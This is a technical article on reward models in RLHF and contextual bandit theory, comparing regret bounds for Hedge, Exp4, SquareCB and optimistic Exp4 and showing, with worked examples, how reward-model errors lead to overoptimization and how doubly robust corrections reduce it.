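# Reward models as stand-ins for missing feedback, and the errors they bring in

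## Learning from partial feedback, and what a reward model adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. Most versions rely on a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings or comparisons to assign a numerical score to any output for a given prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

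A reward model makes up for a shortage of feedback. A person who rates a chatbot's answer judges only that answer, not the countless others the chatbot could have given. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who finds out only what the machine he played pays. The theory is older than chatbots, and it quantifies how much harder learning is without the missing judgments.

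### The repeated game and its regret

The standard model is a game of T rounds. In each round the learner receives a prompt, chooses one of K candidate outputs and collects a reward between 0 and 1. The learner also has a fixed set of N policies, each of them a rule that assigns an output to every prompt. Regret is the total reward the learner loses against the best single policy in that set:

Regret = max over π of E[ Σₜ rₜ(π(xₜ)) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ) ]

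Here xₜ is the prompt in round t, aₜ is the learner's choice, rₜ(a) is the true reward of output a, and E is the average over everything random. *Taking a hint* (Wei, Luo and Agarwal, 2020) uses losses instead of rewards, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. If the best policy would have collected a total reward of 7,000 over 10,000 rounds and the learner collected 6,500, regret is 500, or 0.05 per round. When regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, regret per round shrinks towards zero and the learner ends up about as good as the best policy in the set, though even that policy may be poor.

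Under full-information feedback, the learner sees the reward of every candidate after each round. The simple Hedge algorithm then does as well as any algorithm can, up to a constant. It keeps a weight for each policy, lowers the weight whenever the policy's recommendation turns out badly, and draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that its regret over T rounds with N policies stays below 2√2 · √(T ln N). Squaring the number of policies therefore raises this bound by a factor of only √2.

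Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the output it chose. The corresponding algorithm, Exp4, has regret of at most 2√3 · √(KT ln N) + 1, and Slivkins gives a nearly matching lower bound for every algorithm. The full-information bound has no K under the root. With N = 1,000 policies and K = 100 candidates per prompt, reaching an average regret of 0.05 per round takes about 2,800 rounds with full information and about 276,000, or K times as many, with bandit feedback, ignoring constants.

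*Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) bounds a learner's regret against the best single candidate when the learner sees all K rewards in some rounds (full information) and only one in the others (bandit feedback). The bound contains a square root, and each bandit round adds as much to the quantity under it as 4K full-information rounds do.

For a language model, K is too large for the bandit guarantee to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Once K is far larger than T, the guarantee exceeds T, the largest possible loss, and the lower bound rules out a better guarantee for a policy set rich enough to recommend that many different texts. Both results are worst-case, and they cover cases where the reward of one text reveals nothing about the reward of the same text with a comma moved. Real rewards of similar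 texts are related, and any practical method has to exploit this somehow.

### Importance weighting

Exp4 estimates the missing rewards without a reward model, and its estimates are crude but correct on average. If the learner chooses output a, which had probability p(a) of being chosen, the estimate for a is r(a)/p(a), and the estimate for every other output in that round is 0. For example, an output chosen one time in twenty has its reward multiplied by twenty when it is chosen, which on average makes up for the nineteen rounds in twenty when its estimate is 0. This method is called importance weighting, or inverse propensity scoring.

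Suppose a learner faces the same three outputs in every round and keeps its probabilities fixed. The last column of the table gives the number of rounds it must average over to bring the standard error of its estimate down to 0.1.

| Output | Probability of choice | True reward | Estimate on being chosen | Variance | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 27 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 75 |
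| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12 | 6.84 | 684 |

Output C's estimate is 12 in one round out of twenty and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.6, which is the true reward r. But its variance is r²(1/p − 1), which grows as C's probability p falls. If p is one in a thousand, the learner needs about 36,000 rounds to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.1. If p is zero, the method fails, because the estimate is 0 in every round whatever the true reward.

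The factor K in the bandit bound has the same source. Slivkins's proof uses the average squared estimate, weighting each output by its probability p of being chosen. Each output contributes p · r²/p = r², which is at most 1, so the sum over all K candidates can reach K. With full information, the corresponding average never exceeds 1.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

A reward model replaces these noisy entries with predictions. The idea was used in text generation before the current chatbots. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward estimator for machine translation that learns from preferences between pairs of translations. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one, and most training data for reward models consists of such comparisons.

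The step from comparisons to numbers uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, points out, first served to rate players in games. It supposes that every output y has a hidden score r(x, y) for the prompt x, and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

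When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. To build the reward model, developers usually replace a language model's last step, the prediction of the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on M human comparisons to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is −ln P(winner preferred to loser), which is 0.13 when the model scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser and 2.13 when it scores the winner 2 points lower. Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

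The formula by itself can predict preferences that no rater gave. Suppose 73 percent of raters prefer answer A to B, and 73 percent prefer B to C. The fitted gaps are then about 1 and 1, so A scores 2 points above C, and the formula predicts that 88 percent would prefer A to C, though nobody compared them. If most people actually prefer C to A, the prediction is wrong, and no set of scores can match all three majority preferences. For an answer D that appeared in no comparison, the score depends on what the network has learned about texts like D.

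The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and its effect on the system that uses it. The lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect regret, which sums differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt.

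### Optimizing against the scores

The simplest use of a reward model doesn't change the language model. In best-of-n selection, the system draws n outputs from the base policy (the language model before any optimization against the reward model), scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Each request takes n times the computing. The method also limits how far the result can drift from the base policy, because the system can only choose among outputs that policy produced.

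Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Training raises the probability of outputs with high scores, while a penalty keeps the new policy π near the base policy π₀. The quantity to maximize is

average predicted reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output one takes the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the new policy than under the old, and then averages over the outputs that the new policy produces:

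KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the policies are identical. If the base policy splits evenly between two answers and the new one splits 90 to 10, it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one. It is large when the new policy favours outputs that the base policy almost never produced. Some analyses replace the penalty weight β with a limit D on the divergence. Best-of-n can make no output more than n times as probable as before, so its divergence is at most ln n, or about 2.8 for n = 16.

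The penalized problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where r is now the reward model's score and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its old probability times a factor that is exponential in its score. Errors in the score enter the exponent as well. With β = 0.25, a score that is 0.5 too high makes an output 7.4 times as probable, relative to the alternatives, as it ought to be.

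Sun claims that, for optimization, a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. This is true for best-of-n, which picks the output with the highest score and so uses only the ranking. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. If two reward models rank all outputs the same way but one has larger gaps between the top scores, they lead to different policies.

### Three measures of error

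How accurate a reward model is depends on which outputs one checks, and guarantees differ in the check they require.

One measure of a reward model's error is the average over the training outputs, the ones raters compared. Ordinary validation comes close to measuring this, because held-out comparisons usually come from the same collection. Another is the average error on the outputs that the optimized policy produces. Nobody can compute this before optimization, and it changes as the policy changes. The strictest measure is the largest error over all candidates, including those that no policy has yet produced. Wei and colleagues use this measure to define their total prediction error E. They square the largest gap between predicted and true reward across the K candidates in each round, then sum the squares over the T rounds.

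The three errors can differ widely. For example, a prompt might have 1,000 candidate answers, all equally likely under the base policy. The reward model is off by 0.02 on 999 of them. On the last, a fluent but false answer, it predicts 0.95 when the true reward is 0.05. If the training outputs came from the base policy, the average error on them is 0.021, and the model looks very accurate. If reinforcement learning then moves half the probability to the fluent answer, the average error on the policy's own outputs rises to 0.46. The largest error is 0.9 throughout, and if every round included such an answer, E would be about 8,100 over 10,000 rounds.

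Best-of-16 would do much less damage here. It could select the false answer only if that answer was among its 16 samples, which happens for about 1.6 percent of requests, and the average error on its outputs would be 0.034. Its average error cannot exceed n times the average on the base policy's outputs, for the same reason that its divergence stays below ln n.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes the gap between these measures to developers fitting the reward model to compare outputs and then using it to train a policy, a mismatch that may produce suboptimal policies. Which measure matters depends on the claim. A regret bound for training on predicted rewards must use the largest error, whereas a safety argument for low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage, can use the average error over the policy's outputs.

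With a reward model, a learner can score every candidate in every round and run Hedge on the scores, as if it had full information. This seems to remove the factor K, but the raters have supplied no more judgments than before. The extra scores come from the M comparisons they did make, the Bradley–Terry assumption, and what the underlying language model had learned about text before anyone rated anything. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn that choosing by predicted reward alone fails unless the predictions rank the options in the same order as the true average rewards. They consider that unrealistic in most applications, because the options people want to test are usually missing from the historical data. It is therefore unclear how much of an unrated output's score is evidence about its true reward and how much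 is extrapolation.

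## Training on predicted rewards as if they were real

The simplest way to use a reward model is to run Hedge on its scores as if they were true rewards. The learner needs no importance weights and has no reason to explore, because the reward model scores every output, whether or not the learner chooses it.

### What the errors cost

Write r̂ₜ(a) for the predicted reward of output a in round t, and eₜ for the largest gap between predicted and true reward across the K candidates in that round. Any policy π in the comparison class beats the learner in round t by rₜ(π(xₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ), which may be negative. Adding and subtracting the two predicted rewards splits this difference into three brackets:

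rₜ(π(xₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ) = [rₜ(π(xₜ)) − r̂ₜ(π(xₜ))] + [r̂ₜ(π(xₜ)) − r̂ₜ(aₜ)] + [r̂ₜ(aₜ) − rₜ(aₜ)]

The outer brackets are prediction errors on single outputs, so neither can exceed eₜ. The middle bracket is regret in predicted reward, and Hedge keeps its average total below 2√2 · √(T ln N). Summing over the rounds gives

Regret ≤ 2√2 · √(T ln N) + 2 Σₜ eₜ

If the largest error is e in every round, the last term is 2eT. The bound no longer contains the number of candidates K, but it now has a term that grows in proportion to T. The table compares the per-round values of this guarantee and Exp4's for 1,000 policies and 100 candidates.

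| Rounds | Exp4 | Hedge on scores, e = 0.02 | Hedge on scores, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.21 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0091 | 0.041 | 0.20 |

Training on predicted rewards has a much better guarantee than Exp4 at first. Exp4's guarantee becomes the better one after about 175,000 rounds if the largest error, e, is 0.1, and after about 4.4 million if e is 0.02. With as many candidates as a language model has, this would never happen in practice. The guarantee for predicted rewards also becomes useless once e reaches 0.5, because it allows a loss of 2e per round, and rewards between 0 and 1 already limit the loss to 1.

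Regret can actually grow linearly with the number of rounds. Suppose the same two outputs, with true rewards 0.6 and 0.4, come up in every round, and the reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51. Its largest error is 0.11. Hedge settles on the worse output and loses 0.2 per round, close to the 0.22 that the bound allows. More rounds don't reduce this loss per round, because the learner never receives the true rewards.

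The bound is too pessimistic in one respect. The outer brackets add up to the error on the learner's output minus the error on π's output, so an error that all candidates share cancels out. So we can shift all the scores for a prompt by whatever constant fits best before measuring e. This suits Bradley–Terry scores, which have no fixed zero.

The bound can also be written in terms of E, the sum of the squares eₜ², which Wei and colleagues use as the total prediction error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σₜ eₜ is at most √(T·E), so the extra regret is at most 2√(T·E). For the reward model that overrates one fluent but false answer in every round, E was about 8,100 over 10,000 rounds. The bound on the extra regret is then about 18,000, which is more than the total reward available.

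### One bad output in a thousand

It makes sense to judge a reward model by its largest error, even if it is right about nearly everything. A learner picks outputs with high scores, so it is more likely to pick an output if the model overrates it.

Suppose the true rewards of a base policy's ordinary outputs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and a reward model scores them all exactly right. One output in 1,000 is flawed, with a true reward of −5 and a score of +5. The rewards are on an unbounded scale, as Bradley–Terry scores are. The mean squared error is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. The model would look excellent in ordinary validation, because its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true rewards and it ranks a random pair of outputs correctly about 99.8 percent of the time.

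If none of the n samples is flawed, best-of-n selection returns the best ordinary one, whose average reward is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. If at least one sample is flawed, it almost certainly returns a flawed one, because an ordinary output scores above 5 less than once in three million draws. For n = 100, the chance of drawing no flawed sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905, so the average true reward is 0.905 × 2.51 − 0.095 × 5 = 1.79.

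| n | Chance of a flawed sample | Average predicted reward | Average true reward | Mean squared error on returned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.74 | 1.79 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −1.97 | 63 |

True reward peaks at about 1.90, near n = 50, and then falls while predicted reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization and have also measured it in trained systems. At n = 1,000, the system does worse than if it had returned its first sample unscored. The reward model is the same in every row, so the error on the returned outputs rises from 0.1 to 63 only because selection pressure increases.

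The damage depends on how high the flawed output scores as well as on how bad it is. If the reward model gave the flawed output +2 instead of +5, best-of-1,000 would almost never select it, because some ordinary output among the thousand samples would almost certainly score above 2. Under best-of-n, an error is dangerous when it raises a bad output's score above that of the best good one. The average error over all outputs can't show whether any such error exists.

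### The direct method

People who run websites and clinical studies met this problem long before chatbots, in a task called off-policy evaluation. A website has a log of which advertisement it showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked. It wants to know how a new rule for choosing advertisements would have done, but where the new rule picks a different advertisement, the log has no reward. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, use the name "direct method" for the obvious solution. One fits a model of the reward to the log, then averages the model's predictions for the new policy's choices:

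V̂(π) = average over logged prompts x of r̂(x, π(x))

This is the same move as running Hedge on scores, made once on a fixed log.

The bias of the estimate is the reward model's average error, r̂ − r, over the outputs that the new policy picks. Errors on other outputs don't affect it, and errors of opposite sign cancel. The direct method's advantage over importance weighting is that its variance doesn't grow when the old policy rarely made the new policy's choices. Dudík and colleagues conclude that the direct method usually has much lower variance than importance weighting, but enough bias to make its total error larger.

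Their experiments turned nine public classification datasets, with 4 to 26 classes and 214 to 20,000 examples each, into bandit problems. For every test example, they drew one label at random and revealed only whether it was wrong. They then estimated a trained classifier's error rate from this partial record, repeating the procedure 500 times. Importance weighting was unbiased. The direct method, which used a linear model of the loss, had a much larger bias because that model couldn't capture the classifier's errors. It did so badly on every dataset that they left it out of their next experiment, on learning a policy.

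That comparison favours importance weighting, since every label had a known probability of at least 1 in 26. A language model's outputs have no such guarantee, and a reward model built on a large neural network is far more flexible than a linear one. But flexibility doesn't remove the other source of bias. The longer version of the work, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015), points out that people usually fit the reward model before they know which policy it will evaluate. The model may therefore be accurate in regions the new policy never visits and inaccurate in the ones it prefers. Both papers correct the predictions with the observed rewards.

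Bias can arise even when the model is as simple as an average. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) simulated a bandit algorithm that assigned treatments over 1,000 observations. The paper then used one treatment's average outcome for each type of patient to estimate the value of always giving that treatment. The estimate was substantially biased.

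For example, suppose an option gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a learner tries it once, then tries it a second time only if the first reward was 1. The recorded average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its mean is 0.375, although the option's true mean reward is 0.5. The recorded average is too low on average because the learner stops after a first reward of 0 and never collects the data that would correct it.

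### Scoring every output and still exploring

A learner that gets true rewards for the outputs it chooses can keep refitting its reward model, but it can still miss the best output if it always chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose two outputs have true average rewards of 0.5 and 0.7, and the model starts by predicting 0.5 and 0.4. The learner picks the first output and observes an average reward of 0.5, which matches the prediction. It therefore never tries the second output and loses an average of 0.2 in every round, even though its model makes no error on the output it produces.

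The algorithm SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, introduced, avoids this trap. It uses a regression model to score every candidate and then adds a controlled amount of exploration. In each round it

1. scores all K candidates with the current model and finds the one with the highest predicted reward;
2. gives every other candidate the probability 1 / (K + γ · gap), where the gap is how far its score falls below the top score, and gives the top candidate whatever probability remains;
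3. draws an output, observes its true reward and updates the model with that one result.

A larger γ makes the algorithm favour high scores more strongly. With γ = 40 and three candidates scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the algorithm picks them with probabilities 0.81, 0.14 and 0.04. Foster and Rakhlin call their rule a simple mapping from scores to probabilities and credit it to Abe and Long (1999). Later papers call it inverse gap weighting.

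The guarantee rests on two assumptions. One is realizability: the class F of functions that the model can represent contains a function that gives the correct average reward for every prompt and output. The learner doesn't know which function that is. The other concerns the regression method. Its squared prediction errors on the outputs drawn, added up over the T rounds, may exceed those of the best function in F by at most an amount Reg_Sq, even though the learner's own earlier choices determine which outputs come up. If F is finite, a suitable method achieves an excess of at most 2 ln|F|, where |F| is the number of functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, Foster and Rakhlin then prove,

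Regret ≤ 4√(KT · Reg_Sq) + 8√(KT ln(2/δ))

The core of the proof is an inequality that holds in every single round, whatever the true rewards are:

expected regret ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) · (expected squared error on the output drawn)

So if the learner loses much in a round, the model's prediction was probably far off for an output the learner was likely to draw. The regression uses these errors to update the model, and the assumption on Reg_Sq limits their total. Summing over rounds and choosing γ to balance the two terms gives a regret of order √(KT · Reg_Sq).

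The factor K comes from exploration. A candidate with gap u has probability 1/(K + γu), so trying it lowers the predicted reward by u/(K + γu) on average, which is less than 1/γ. With K − 1 such candidates, the total loss can approach K/γ per round. Raising γ reduces this loss, but a good output with a mistakenly low score then comes up less often, so the mistake lasts longer.

K therefore stays in the bound even when the model class is correct. In the plain bandit problem, with no prompts and K unrelated options, a regression method can achieve an excess of only ln K, but the lowest possible regret is of order √(KT). Foster and Rakhlin note that any algorithm designed to work with every regression method must have a factor of about √K in its regret. The factor remains in *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026), which treats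 learners that choose several items at once. For a single item, its bound reduces to order √(KT ln|F|), again under realizability.

Regret can be lower with a class that links the rewards of different outputs. If reward is a linear function of known features of the output, other algorithms have regret that grows only with the logarithm of K. We likewise hope that a reward model learns something about unrated texts from similar rated ones, but the theoretical guarantee depends on the link being correct.

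Running Hedge on scores requires the reward model in use to be accurate on all candidates. SquareCB can start with a model that is wrong almost everywhere, as long as its class contains an accurate function, because it learns which function is right by trying outputs and observing their true rewards. A developer who trains a language model against a frozen reward model has no such observations.

SquareCB's exploration is also impractical for free text. With a million candidates, 10,000 rounds and a class of 1,000 functions, the theorem (at δ = 0.05) sets γ to about 23,900. If every other candidate trails the best one by 0.5, the algorithm chooses the best one in only 1.2 percent of rounds. Foster and Rakhlin designed it for rich model classes and small numbers of actions, where it has done well. According to their later *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*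 (2023), it is included in Vowpal Wabbit, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and in Meta's Pearl library, with documented uses at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

### When no model in the class is right

Realizability is a strong assumption for human judgments of text, and the 2020 paper also covers its failure. Suppose the best function in the class differs from the true average reward by up to ε on some prompts and outputs. With γ adjusted to allow for this, Foster and Rakhlin show that SquareCB's expected regret, against any policy whatever, is at most

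2√(KT · Reg_Sq) + 5ε√K · T

The linear term returns, now with a factor of √K. Regression can't reduce the squared error below about ε², and the single-round inequality multiplies that error by γ. The regret per round is then roughly K/γ from exploration plus γε² from error that more data can't remove. The best choice of γ makes this sum proportional to ε√K.

For 100 candidates and ε = 0.02, SquareCB's term 5ε√K equals 1, so its bound is vacuous. Hedge, run on the scores of a reward model with largest error 0.02, has a linear term of only 0.04 per round. However, SquareCB's ε is the error of the best function in the class, which nobody has identified in advance, while Hedge's e is the largest error of the reward model the developer has. With 100 candidates, SquareCB has the smaller linear term only if ε is less than e/25. Both terms come from upper bounds, so the method with the better guarantee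 may not earn more reward in a given application.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, relax the definition of ε. They take the largest error across the candidates in each round, square it, average over the T rounds that occur, and take the square root, rather than using the largest error over all conceivable prompts. For the best function in the class this equals √(E/T), so a model's large errors on a few prompts are averaged with its smaller errors on the rest. Within a round, however, the measure is still the largest error over all candidates, so accurate predictions for the other candidates do not offset the error on a single overrated output, like the fluent false answer.

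The right γ depends on ε, which the learner doesn't know and apparently can't estimate without the true rewards. Their algorithm therefore runs about ln T copies of a SquareCB variant, each with a γ suited to a different guess at ε, and uses another bandit algorithm to learn which copy to follow. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is as low as if the learner had known ε.

Better algorithms can't remove the linear term. For rewards that are approximately linear in d features, Foster and colleagues cite a proof by Lattimore and others that regret must grow at least in proportion to d√T + ε√d · T in the worst case. For such models, the regret from misspecification therefore includes a factor of √d when there are very many candidates, while SquareCB's factor of √K is better when there are few. With a few thousand features, √d is above 50, so an error of ε = 0.01 in the best available model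 can, up to a constant factor, lose half the reward in every round.

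## Correcting predictions with the reward that is observed

A deployed system can often collect the true reward in each round, but only for the output it chose. Wei and colleagues study a learner that has this reward and a predicted reward for every candidate. Their guarantees hold for any predictor, even one whose errors an adversary picked in advance, so they don't depend on some model in a class being right.

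Their formulas use losses (1 minus the reward), where ℓₜ(a) is the true loss of output a in round t and mₜ(a) is its predicted loss. Switching from rewards to losses doesn't change the size of the prediction errors, so the total prediction error E stays the same.

### A prediction plus a weighted correction

After each round, the learner estimates the loss of every candidate. For the output it chose, which had probability pₜ(a), the estimate is

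ℓ̂ₜ(a) = (ℓₜ(a) − mₜ(a)) / pₜ(a) + mₜ(a)

For every other candidate, the estimate is the prediction mₜ(a). The learner thus importance-weights the prediction's error instead of the whole loss. If all predictions are 0, the formula reduces to ordinary importance weighting.

The estimate is correct on average however bad the predictor is. With probability p the learner chooses the output and gets (ℓ − m)/p + m, and otherwise it gets m. The average is therefore

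p · [(ℓ − m)/p + m] + (1 − p) · m = ℓ

and the prediction cancels. Its quality matters only for the variance, which is (ℓ − m)² · (1/p − 1). Take the output C from the earlier example, which the learner chose one time in twenty and whose true reward was 0.6, a loss of 0.4. The table shows how many rounds the learner must average over to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

| Predicted loss | Estimate when chosen | Variance | Rounds needed |
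|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (exact) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 0.7 | −5.3 | 1.71 | 171 |
| 1.0 | −11 | 6.84 | 684 |

The last row gives the same 684 rounds as plain importance weighting on rewards, because that method in effect predicts a reward of 0 for everything.

Dudík and colleagues, whose experiments showed how biased the direct method can be, call this estimator doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. A learner that draws its own outputs knows the probabilities exactly, so the correction fails only for outputs the learner never tries, where the estimate stays equal to the prediction.

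### Why prompts make the problem harder

Since the noise in the estimates shrinks with E, one might expect regret to shrink from order √T to order √E. It does when there are no prompts, so that the same K candidates return in every round and each policy simply sticks to one of them. Wei and Luo (2018), in *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits*, combine the corrected estimator with a log-barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as any candidate's probability approaches zero. *Improved Path-length Regret Bounds for Bandits* (2019) gives their bound, without constants, as

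Regret ≤ (K ln T)/η + η · Σₜ (ℓₜ(aₜ) − mₜ(aₜ))²

where η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly each estimate moves the probabilities. The sum counts only errors on chosen outputs and can't exceed E, so the best η gives regret of order √(K · E · ln T). The predictions needn't come from a trained model. For instance, Wei and Luo predict that each candidate will have the loss it had when the learner last chose it, and regret then depends on how much the losses change over time.

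With prompts, the learner must weigh N policies instead of K candidates, and a log-barrier over policies makes regret grow polynomially with N. If N ln T simply replaced K ln T in the bound, that quantity would be 13,800 for 1,000 policies and a million rounds. With exponential weights, which Hedge and Exp4 use, the corresponding quantity is ln N, or 6.9.

Exponential weights, however, handle large negative estimates badly. Their usual analysis requires ℓ̂ − m to stay above −1/η. Suppose an output has a predicted loss of 0.9, a true loss of 0.1 and a probability of one in a thousand. If the learner chooses it, ℓ̂ − m is −800. Giving every output a probability of at least η would keep ℓ̂ − m from falling below −1/η, but the extra exploration adds about ηTK to the regret, which brings it back to order √T.

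Wei and colleagues start from a weaker inequality that holds without any such condition:

estimated regret ≤ (ln N)/η + 2η · Σₜ (ℓ̂ₜ(aₜ) − mₜ(aₜ))²

The usual inequality multiplies each square by the probability of the chosen output. Without that factor, rarely chosen outputs contribute more noise, so the learner still has to explore a little. If it explores all K candidates uniformly in a small share of rounds, the inequality gives regret of order (E·T)^(1/3), which is 464 for a million rounds and E = 100, compared with 1,000 for √T. Restricting the exploration lowers the 464 to 316.

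### Optimistic Exp4 with action remapping

The improved algorithm has three settings: the learning rate η, an exploration share μ and a threshold σ. In each round it

1. finds the output with the lowest predicted loss and shortlists every output whose predicted loss is at most σ higher;
2. remaps the other outputs, so that a policy recommending one of them counts as recommending the best-looking output;
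3. takes each policy's weight from past rounds and multiplies it by exp(−η · predicted loss of its remapped recommendation);
4. follows a policy drawn according to these weights with probability 1 − μ, and otherwise draws an output uniformly from the shortlist;
5. observes the true loss, computes the corrected estimates, and multiplies each policy's weight from past rounds by exp(−η · estimated loss of its remapped recommendation).

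Step 3 is the optimistic part, because it treats the predictions as true before any evidence arrives. Step 5 goes back to the weights from before step 3, so the corrected estimate replaces the prediction and the learner doesn't count the same loss twice.

Suppose the predicted losses of outputs A, B, C and D are 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.70, and σ is 0.1. The shortlist is A, B and C. Suppose also that policies with 50, 30, 5 and 15 percent of the weight recommend A, B, C and D, respectively. D is not on the shortlist, so its share goes to A, which then has 65 percent. With μ = 0.03, the learner draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06, and never draws D. If it draws C and observes a loss of 0.15, which is 0.10 lower than predicted, the estimate for C becomes −1.46. A and B keep their predictions, so the policies that recommended C gain weight. The policies that recommended D are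 treated the same as those that recommended A.

### Where the regret comes from

The theorem for this algorithm bounds regret by five terms:

Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + 2ηK²E/μ + μTσ + 2μ√(ET) + E/σ

The table gives their sizes for a million rounds and E = 10, with K and ln N set to 1 to show only the dependence on T and E. The recommended settings are then μ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1.

| Term | Source of the regret | Size |
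|---|---|---|
| (ln N)/η | finding out which policy is best | 100 |
| 2ηK²E/μ | noise in the corrected estimates | 200 |
| μTσ | exploring outputs that look up to σ worse | 100 |
| 2μ√(ET) | exploring outputs that are worse than they look | 6 |
| E/σ | replacing outputs that are not on the shortlist | 100 |

The noise term follows from the weaker inequality. On average over the draw, each shortlisted output contributes its squared error divided by its probability. Step 4 keeps that probability at μ/K or more, and the shortlist has at most K outputs, so a round with largest error eₜ contributes at most K²eₜ²/μ.

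The two exploration terms are small because the learner explores only the shortlist. Predicted losses on the shortlist differ by at most σ, and each is off by at most eₜ, so the loss of a random draw is at most σ + 2eₜ higher than that of the output it replaces. The learner makes such draws in a fraction μ of the rounds. Exploring all candidates uniformly could add μT to the total loss, and μT is 1,000 here.

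The last term is the bias from remapping. When the best policy recommends an output that is not on the shortlist, the learner replaces it with the output that the model ranks best, whose predicted loss is lower by more than σ. The replacement's true loss can be higher by at most 2eₜ − σ, where eₜ is the largest prediction error in that round, so remapping adds no loss when eₜ is below σ/2. Since 2eₜ − σ never exceeds eₜ²/σ, the total bias is at most E/σ.

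When remapping does lower the reward, the learner cannot detect this. Like a learner that always picks the output with the highest predicted reward, it never tries a good output that the predictor scores badly, so the estimator never corrects the score.

An overrated output can do the same damage by pushing every other candidate off the shortlist. The fluent but false answer from the earlier example has a predicted loss of 0.05 and a true loss of 0.95. If σ is 0.1 and every other candidate has a predicted loss above 0.15, this answer is the only one on the shortlist. The learner repeatedly observes a loss of 0.95, but every policy counts as recommending the same answer, so the policies' relative weights don't change.

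A learner that knows E avoids this, because the recommended threshold grows with E. With K and ln N set to 1, the threshold is √E / T^(1/4). Over a million rounds, it reaches 1 when E = 1,000, and the predictor then excludes no candidates from the shortlist.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

With these settings, regret is of order √E · T^(1/4). When E is larger than about √T, the learner can switch to plain Exp4, so the guarantee is the smaller of √T and √E · T^(1/4). Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this guarantee, apart from logarithms and the dependence on K and N. When the learner doesn't know E, they achieve regret of order √E · T^(1/3). The next table gives all three guarantees for T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, K and N. On the same scale, the guarantee for Exp4 without a predictor is 1,000.

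| E | Root-mean-square largest error | No prompts | Prompts, E known | Prompts, E unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 32 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 3 | 100 | 316 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 32 | 1,000 | 3,162 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 316 | 1,000 | 31,623 |

A predictor thus helps only if E is below 1,000, or below 100 if the learner doesn't know E. Its largest error over the candidates must typically be under 0.03 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner that always picks the output with the lowest predicted loss can lose 2eₜ per round, or up to 6,300 in total at E = 10, while the corrected learner's guarantee at that E is of order 100.

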